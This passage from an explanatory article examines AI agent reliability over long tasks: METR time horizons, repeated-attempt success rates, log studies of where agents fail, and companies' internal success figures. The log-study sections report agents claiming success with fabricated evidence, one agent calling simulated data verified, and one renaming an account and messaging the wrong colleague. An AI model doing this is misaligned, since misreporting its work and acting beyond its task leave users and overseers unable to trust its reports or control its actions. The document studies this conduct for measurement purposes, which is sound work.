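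That suggests the hazard rises as agents get deeper into a task, but the finding is fragile. In the larger Time Horizon 1.1 data, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one in the main analysis. When Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed people on, none of the ten did.

The method also relies on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. It requires runs of the same task to be independent. If shared infrastructure or nearly deterministic output makes runs agree more often than independent runs would, the result will look like a rising hazard. Comparing separate batches removes some but not all of this agreement. Zhao also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same among short tasks as among long ones, that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun didn't distort the sample, and that the overall curve is logistic. Errors in the recorded human times may instead hide a rising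 hazard.

Even if all of this holds, interpreting the result as a hazard within a task assumes that a 4-hour task behaves like the first half of an 8-hour one. If it doesn't, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, so that the 8-hour task is more than twice as hard from the start. Zhao concludes that settling this requires experiments on the same task at several lengths, ideally cut short at different points.

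Ord's claim that agents become steadier as a task goes on currently lacks support, and the opposite claim has only a little. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint in which Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to the preprint's title, the choice between them hardly affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish how success rates from repeated attempts are distributed across tasks, which a single horizon doesn't show.

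### Half the time, or half the tasks

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon might succeed half the time on every two-hour task, or it might always succeed on half of those tasks and always fail on the other half. The horizon is the same in both cases, but a deployer would use the two agents very differently.

GPT-5 lay in between. METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. The table compares the three situations, assuming for simplicity that GPT-5 has an even chance of solving each task it sometimes solved.

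| Two-hour tasks | One run succeeds | All four runs succeed | At least one of four succeeds | A retry succeeds after one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task has an even chance | 50% | 6% | 94% | 50% |
| Half always succeed, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5's thirds | 50% | 35% | 65% | 17% |

If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at each task, retrying works very well, as long as the deployer has a way to recognise a correct result. Four attempts at a task are very likely to include a correct one, but without a check the deployer can't tell which it is.

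If an agent always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the other half, retrying wastes money. But the agent is easier to deploy on repetitive work, because one trial of each kind of task would show which ones to give it and which to leave to people.

GPT-5's mixture was closer to the second case. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt would work dropped to about one in six, and after two failures it was one in ten. A deployer with a reliable check might reasonably retry once or twice and then pass the job to a person.

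Whether an agent appears to always or never complete a task also depends on the number of attempts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which reports experiments with a small coding agent, notes that a task with a one-in-ten chance of success will still go unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Likewise, a task that fails one time in ten will succeed in all eight runs 43% of the time, so eight successes in a row are weak evidence of 99% reliability. The agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its first runs. Eight more attempts at each, with a modified agent, produced 10 successes in 664 runs. Most of those tasks were effectively out of reach, but the agent had only been unlucky on a few.

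### Several successes in a row

Researchers measure repeatability by the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, written pass^k. (This k is unrelated to the k in the Weibull curve.) Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría applied this measure to METR's data in another October 2026 preprint. Zhao reports that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's original data, and 2.39 times shorter in version 1.1. At either ratio, a 10-hour horizon would shrink to a little over four hours.

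If tasks of the same length were all equally hard, an agent would need an 84% success rate on each run to succeed four times in a row half the time. On our logistic curve with b = 0.8, tasks would have to be one-eighth as long to reach that rate. If every task either always or never succeeded, the horizon would not shrink. The measured ratio falls between these extremes because agents tend to succeed on the same tasks from run to run, as Nguyen and Fithian also found when they compared runs.

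Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in this respect. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business jobs, such as processing a refund, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed.

| Model | One run succeeds | All 20 runs succeed |
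| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 was only 15 percentage points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B on a single run, but it completed more than four times as many jobs in all 20 attempts. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every job, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about three times in 10,000. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on jobs that it completes almost every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the jobs at least once, but few of them dependably.

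Qwen's 89% overstates how well retrying would work in an office, because Li and colleagues reset the records before every attempt. In an office, a refund sent to the wrong customer would still be there when the agent tried again. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after valid-looking changes, with no error to prompt a retry.

Agents may not be much help in spotting these failures. Researchers at Princeton University, summarising results related to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), found a substantial gap in every model they tested between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. Recent models express confidence that is closer to their average accuracy, but they have not become better at telling which tasks they will get right. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer does not help its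 user decide which answers to check first.

### Is the published 80% horizon too long?

The 80% horizon can also mean two different things, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Jonas Moss distinguishes them in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. In Moss's model, the two are the same at 50% but differ at 80%, because an unusually easy task can raise the agent's chance by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by as many as 80.

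A deployer who doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard needs the marginal figure, which Moss estimated to be about a tenth of the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon came to 21 minutes and the marginal one to less than a minute, while METR's published figure was 15 minutes. For the strongest models of early 2026, the marginal figure was about six minutes, which Moss thought sounded rather short but believable for getting a task right on the first try.

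METR's side objected in the comments that its curve already includes the spread in difficulty, because METR fits the success rate at one hour to every run on every task of that length. Moss withdrew the claim that METR had computed the typical horizon, but maintained that METR's figure matched neither definition exactly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and agreed that the marginal definition was right. That model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's low figures came from tasks with guessed lengths. If METR lists a 4-hour task as one hour, it looks like an extraordinarily hard one-hour task.

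This is a plausible explanation, given how inaccurate the guesses are, and Moss agreed that human times need proper modelling. The tenfold reduction is therefore probably too pessimistic for METR's published figures. But two careful analyses of nearly the same data put the 80% horizon on opposite sides of METR's estimate, so even at this modest level of reliability the horizon is uncertain several-fold. This matters less for forecasts. Moss found that, assuming steady exponential growth, switching definitions moved the dates at which models reach a given length by one to two years at most, because it changes all models' horizons by a similar factor.

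### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, since failures would be rare. The tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time people on reliably. By the calculations above, testing an agent with a 10-hour horizon would require tasks of a few minutes or less. At that length, a person's time depends heavily on how quickly they read the instructions.

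A 99% horizon would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If two in every hundred tasks have a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, no agent can reach 99% at any length, though the same fault would hardly move a 50% horizon. Choosing between the competing curves would take even more data. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks at failure rates around one in 10,000.

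METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That would hold if every model's curve had the same slope, but the fitted slopes vary. Zhao's reported values give a 99% horizon of about a minute for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, although the newer model's 50% horizon is more than twice as long. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be less dependable on one-minute jobs. Its flatter curve probably reflects the shortage of hard tasks, and that small change in slope is enough to cut the calculated 99% horizon to about a third.

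## Where in a long task do agents fail?

Success rates don't show where in a task an agent went wrong. To find out, researchers read the logs of failed runs step by step, or build artificial tasks in which only one kind of mistake is possible. An agent may start from a bad plan, make a mistake while carrying out a good one, lose track of its goal or of facts it learned earlier, or fail to check its work and stop. Many failed runs involve several of these failures.

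### Wrong from the start

In one task, GPT-5 had to build a small website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent continued as if it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository.

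Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe this run, one of 1,184 failures they studied on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people independently checked them against the full log. The labels marked the decisive error (the mistake that made the run fail), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, where a step is one round of reasoning and one action. Half the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16.

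The most common cause of failure, in 31% of the runs, was acting on an assumption the agent hadn't checked. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro found that `sudo` wasn't installed, assumed it lacked permission to create a folder, and set everything up somewhere else. In another 24% of the runs, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge, and in 15% it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. In 58% of all failures, the agent already had the information that would have prevented the error.

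Planning errors also seem to matter more as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, or by joining several tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks got longer, planning errors, such as deleting a database backup before the data transfer has finished, and forgotten constraints each made up a growing share of failures. An AI judge classified most of the failures. On a sample of 40 runs, it agreed with human experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

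Agents that plan only one step at a time struggle to recover from an early mistake. In the experiments of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, such agents rarely recovered, while agents that looked ahead recovered no matter when they made their first mistake. The problems had fixed rules and no surprises, so the environment can't have caused the difference.

Some agents fail near the start of a long task. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) 396 tasks that would take people anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. The average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before it had completed the first part of the task rose from 1% to 25%. Khanal, Tao and Zhou take this as a sign that an agent tends to persist in an early error, though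 the first part of a long task may also be harder.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a model gets when it needs no plan or knowledge of its own. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. Since the list of words and the dictionary supply the plan and the knowledge, any failure must come from execution.

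If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. This is Ord's constant hazard, counted in steps instead of hours. For a required success rate s, the horizon in steps is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
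| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially even while gains on short benchmarks shrink.

The models made mistakes much sooner than the formula predicts. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without any written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half its sequences within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Models could look up numbers almost perfectly over long runs, and could add pairs of numbers almost perfectly too, but they struggled to keep the total up to date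 while doing both. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task didn't require any extra knowledge they might have.

Models could handle much longer tasks when they reasoned in text before answering. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn and still get the right total 80% of the time. Without reasoning, the very large DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, these last three lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, so a test of single steps could hardly have distinguished the three models.

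The experiment shows that poor execution alone can ruin a long task. Because none of the models had to plan, it can't show how often execution is to blame in ordinary work, so it doesn't contradict Wang, Bai and colleagues, who found that planning errors grow with task length. Zhao and colleagues attributed only 9% of the Terminal-Bench failures to an agent choosing a reasonable approach and then carrying it out badly. A coding agent can also avoid some execution errors, such as mistakes in adding up 2,000 numbers, by writing a program.

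### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell over successive turns. They considered whether the growing text made the task harder regardless of its content, or whether the model's earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely.

To test how earlier mistakes affect later accuracy, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each answer by whether the model had correctly updated the running total from the previous turn, so an inherited wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens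 because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Reasoning models were less prone to it, but bigger models weren't. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Asking models to recheck their totals worked poorly. The Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

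The paper also reviews published failures on more realistic tasks and judges that a similar pattern appeared in 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on household chores in a text-based world. It acknowledges that these figures are subjective, because it is often unclear which steps in such a run are correct.

Models from 2026 still show the effect in some form. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the conversation and asked three commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve the problem again. Performance dropped by up to 38% in maths and 40% in coding. The problem sets were small, and the coding problems were ones the model had already failed once. In small open-weight models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least a further 14%.

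Reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models a wrong solution, usually written by another model, and told them to check it before writing their own. On a set of hard competition problems from 2025, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 59% to 21%. Warning the models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. On number puzzles, their new answers stayed similar in structure to the wrong one.

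This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 result, but the tasks differ. In the running-total task, a reasoning model could do well without looking at its earlier answers, while Cheng and colleagues made the models examine the faulty solution. A coding agent's work is closer to the second task, since it has to build on the files it has already written.

These experiments don't cover the models of late 2026. There is evidence that those models still do worse on longer tasks, but no evidence that earlier mistakes are the reason. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), agents write code that produces working 3D scenes, in which each event has to set off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on scenes with 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's score fell about as much when it ran in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so part of the decline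 depends on the software around the model.

### Losing the goal or the facts

A long task requires an agent to remember things it learned many steps earlier. Pai and Xian (2026) tested this in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* by having a model compute MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a 32-character code. Tools did all the arithmetic, so the model only had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four numbers correctly from one call to the next.

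At 99% accuracy per call, a model would complete this task of nearly 200 dependent steps 14% of the time. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b returned a code in 34 runs through one provider, and 21 of the codes were correct. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, though some of these were development runs cut short. Counting all 105 runs, it succeeded 20% of the time. So even a fairly small model can carry exact information across that many steps, but not reliably.

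Keeping the model's reasoning in its context made the largest difference. When Pai and Xian removed the reasoning after each turn, success collapsed. The model also failed, usually within the first 24 calls, when they kept the text but moved it from the dedicated reasoning channel into ordinary visible messages. An agent can therefore lose track of its task because of how a provider handles messages, even if the model hasn't changed.

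Experiments with shortening the history gave conflicting results. In the running-total task, keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite on tasks such as tracking several account balances, where success fell faster with length when the agent saw a shortened history. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that reappeared in their instructions on every turn, but it helped none of the ten models on long tasks and hurt six. The effect of such changes probably depends on what the agent loses and what it gets in return. A running sum requires only the latest total, and dropping older turns also removes old mistakes. Most work depends on more than the latest result, and taking notes uses up steps and context.

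Agents have particular trouble with facts that aren't visible when they need them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those that would take 137 to 163 minutes. Agents scored lowest when they had to infer something the instructions left out, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information, or notice that something had changed during the task.

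Goal drift, a gradual departure from what the user asked for, is harder to show. The closest of these results is from Wang, Bai and colleagues, who found that forgotten constraints became more common on longer tasks. The 15% of Terminal-Bench failures that violated a stated requirement count as drift only where the agent forgot the requirement, rather than never taking it into account.

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner, noted drift in 36 of the 95 failed runs they analysed. They also found ten runs in which the goal was lost before the work began, because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or altered question. A test of drift would have to establish that the agent had the right goal at first and then check at intervals whether it still did.

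Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, comes closer to such a test because the agent runs the same simple business throughout. According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had runs that broke down when the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. These failures show that an agent can lose track of an easy job, but misreading a schedule is a factual mistake and needn't involve a change of goal.

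### Not checking and not stopping

Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs, the agent made at least one error and repaired it, typically within five steps. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible sign of trouble. The agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before it was too late in only 37% of the failed ones.

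Wang and colleagues found much the same in 95 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions and writing programs. In 68 of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop returned in a different form.

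Even when a run is past saving, few agents stop. The table shows what agents mainly did after that point in the Terminal-Bench failures.

| What the agent mainly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
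| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents made up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where this wasn't their main activity. They nearly always started at or after the point of no return, so the fabrication was mostly a response to failure rather than its cause.

The Alex Turner run is an extreme case of an agent not stopping. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent. Counting steps doesn't show which ones matter. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't have changed the account name back.

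Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have addressed each error. A separate judge, reading the evidence that the agents had ignored, could have caught 74% of them. Setting the task's requirements and limits in writing at the start would have covered 67%, and checking beliefs against the actual environment before acting on them would have covered 43%. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have gone back to the same faulty plan, instructions or stopping rule. These judgements are based on the logs, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Claude did all the labelling, and no human checked its labels. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human choice.

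Finding a failure in a finished log is easier than detecting it in time to intervene. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and predict whether they were already past recovery. It was usually right when it flagged a run, but it caught at most 29% of the doomed runs, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures while recovery was still possible. It did better when it was given the task's requirements, because many errors look like ordinary work without them.

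Better scaffolds can prevent some of these failures. *StateM* (2026) describes one that divides the work into explicit stages and checks each transition between them. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against a reference score of 83%. The scaffold was meant to keep agents from losing track of changing information, skipping known procedures or stopping too early. If those were the failures it removed, GPT-5.5 could already do much of the work it had been failing. By comparison, the 2025 models in Zhao and colleagues' log study passed only 19% to 45% of their Terminal-Bench tasks, so newer models must have overcome many of the errors in those logs.

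Some failures start outside the agent. In 26 of 58 published runs of one system, Magentic-One, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the original data mostly blamed these failures on one of the agents, often the one that browsed the web.

### Early, late or at particular kinds of step?

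In both log studies, decisive errors came early. Zhao and colleagues put the median decisive error at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Wang and colleagues put it 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run.

Other evidence suggests that agents fail more often late in a task. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered less accurately in the later parts of a task. Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

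These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because an agent that has gone wrong often keeps going for a long time, which lengthens the run and makes the error seem earlier in it. The Alex Turner agent spent 81 turns waiting, so any mistake it made before that would count as early, however much of the job it had already done.

Fatal errors would also tend to come early if every step were equally risky. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 40 steps. It fails 87% of the time, and in half of those failures the mistake comes by step 12. Few agents make their first fatal mistake at step 30 because few survive the first 29 steps. The log studies are therefore a reason to look for errors early, but they don't show that an early step is more dangerous than a late one.

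The decline in later steps may reflect earlier errors as well as new ones. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 5, every later balance may be wrong even if it makes no further mistakes. Mittal notes that agents rarely recovered after their first error, so the fall from 58% to 44% may consist largely of old errors carried forward. Later questions in a data analysis also tend to depend on more earlier results, and accuracy in *LongDS-Bench* fell as the number of these dependencies rose. Sinha and colleagues provide cleaner evidence of a real decline because they didn't count inherited errors, but their experiment tested only a running sum.

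Mittal's main claim is that success follows a "geometric law", the same p^H as in Sinha and colleagues' formula. Across 10,664 runs of nine mostly small or old models, this curve fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the paper's forecasts don't follow from the law. At the average step accuracy of 0.61, the chance of completing eight steps is 0.61^8, or about 2%, but Mittal gives 42%. For 100 steps, the chance is practically zero, but Mittal gives 24%. No single step accuracy could produce both forecasts, since the eight-step forecast requires about 90% and the 100-step forecast about 98.6%.

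Mittal doesn't explain the discrepancy. The forecasts may average separate curves for each model and task, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average up at 100 steps. The 24% would then come from a mixture of agents that almost always succeed and agents that almost always fail. In any case, the published forecasts are not a sound basis for estimating how a particular agent will do.

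The law also fits poorly on the task where success rates fell most sharply. The agent had to follow a chain of links, each visible only after it opened the one before. Seven of the nine models always managed two links, and none managed sixteen more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. A constant risk per step would have predicted 76% for sixteen. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. This law doesn't settle the question, because its prediction was far off even on a simple chain.

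Failure seems to depend more on what a step requires than on when it comes in the task. In the MD5 runs, the most common new error was in rotating the four numbers into their new positions, a step that recurs in every round. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did. In the computer-use tests, agents had trouble with hidden or changing information. In three kinds of task, Mittal gave the agent one instruction at a time. Of these, success fell fastest when the agent had to apply a series of edits to a short string, where one wrong edit makes every later result wrong. The strongest models' success fell least when they only had to follow one variable through a list of assignments.

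The best evidence that length alone doesn't determine how well agents do comes from Khanal and colleagues, who scored agents on how much of each task they completed. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks and from 0.80 to 0.63 on web research. On document processing, such as merging spreadsheets or reconciling technical specifications, it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length requires 15 to 25. People spend much of that hour reading, and a model can read a long document in one step. Tasks that take a person equally long can therefore give an agent very different numbers of chances to make a mistake.

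## Do measured horizons hold in real work?

In October 2026, coding agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, counting only the cases where nobody stepped in to help. METR's tests suggest a much longer horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on those tests. AI companies have just begun to publish such internal figures, and each counts success differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is real.

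### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers its research staff's everyday sessions with coding agents from January to July. An AI agent judged whether the researcher got what they asked for in each session and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so the results describe the part of the work that is easier to check. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

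Success rates generally rose over those months, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so the fair comparison is with tasks that agents finished alone.

OpenAI gave those figures in a November follow-up with the same main title.

| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March | Completed without intervention, October |
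| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Such a change could raise the success rate substantially even if agents did not improve. Suppose agents consistently complete 70% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If clear tasks grow from 22% to 60% of what researchers assign, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

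The table could also understate how much the agents improved. In September OpenAI observed that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, and the tasks within each band may also have become harder.

Two success rates are just enough to draw METR's curve, if the bands are treated as tasks of three and six hours. On that curve, the 50% horizon rose from about 55 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. METR's tests give a similar doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. But the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17. These numbers are rough, because a curve through two points always fits perfectly and 17 minutes is far below the shorter band.

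Requiring an agent to finish alone is also a strict standard for a tool that people supervise. Some researchers will have interrupted runs that would have succeeded, and one correction takes little effort compared with several hours of work. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in a hypothetical trade for three months' access to frontier agents. Yet the same researchers' agents failed to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

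This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate.

### Google and Anthropic measure other things

Google DeepMind's figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

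The remaining 12% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Google's share covers code changes of every size, while OpenAI's covers delegated tasks within one range of lengths. A code change that a person steered may also have succeeded, and would then count as a success in OpenAI's September figures.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate therefore measures how much work Anthropic gives Claude, not how often Claude succeeds at tasks of a given length.

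An outside assessment doesn't give a horizon for Anthropic's own work either. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published findings concern the pace of progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up.

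### Naam's thirtyfold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam quantifies the difference between tests and use. He takes scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and converts them into METR-style 80% horizons. He then compares these with the 80% horizons he finds in the OpenAI and Google data. METR did not measure the benchmark horizons in this comparison; they come from Naam's own conversion.

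| Benchmark or forecast figure at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI conversion, matched to the models in use | 33 | 41 |
| ECI conversion, best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these multiples gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 17 minutes from the rough curve above. If Naam used the same internal figures in the first row, the matched conversions are between six and seven hours.

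Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The rough curve supports his claim about the 80% horizon, but at 50% success it shows growth nearly as fast as METR's, so the slowdown may be limited to high reliability.

He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He doesn't blame their makers, who had no data on real use at the time, and he credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it. He also lists three objections to his own argument: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

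### How much could each objection explain?

The conversion from the ECI is the weakest part of the comparison, because a horizon in hours implies how many times better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

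A single index also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an overall ECI of 166, but 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. METR's tasks are mostly software, so converting the overall score to a time horizon would overestimate how long the model's horizon is.

METR's own figures allow a comparison without the index. Its 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes in February. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the best models would have reached three and a half hours by 1 September, or about six hours if they doubled every 89 days. Those horizons are 18 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, instead of 133 times. The index could therefore account for most of Naam's largest multiples, but for less than half of the matched multiple. Even without extrapolation, Opus 4.6's 70 minutes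 is about six times the horizon OpenAI's researchers got from newer models.

Differences between companies explain little of the 33-fold gap, since Naam matched that figure to the models in use. These differences could explain why the gap grows fourfold when he switches to the best models anywhere. Anthropic may well get longer horizons from its agents than OpenAI does, but the figures Anthropic has released can't show this. On the overall ECI, its Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra.

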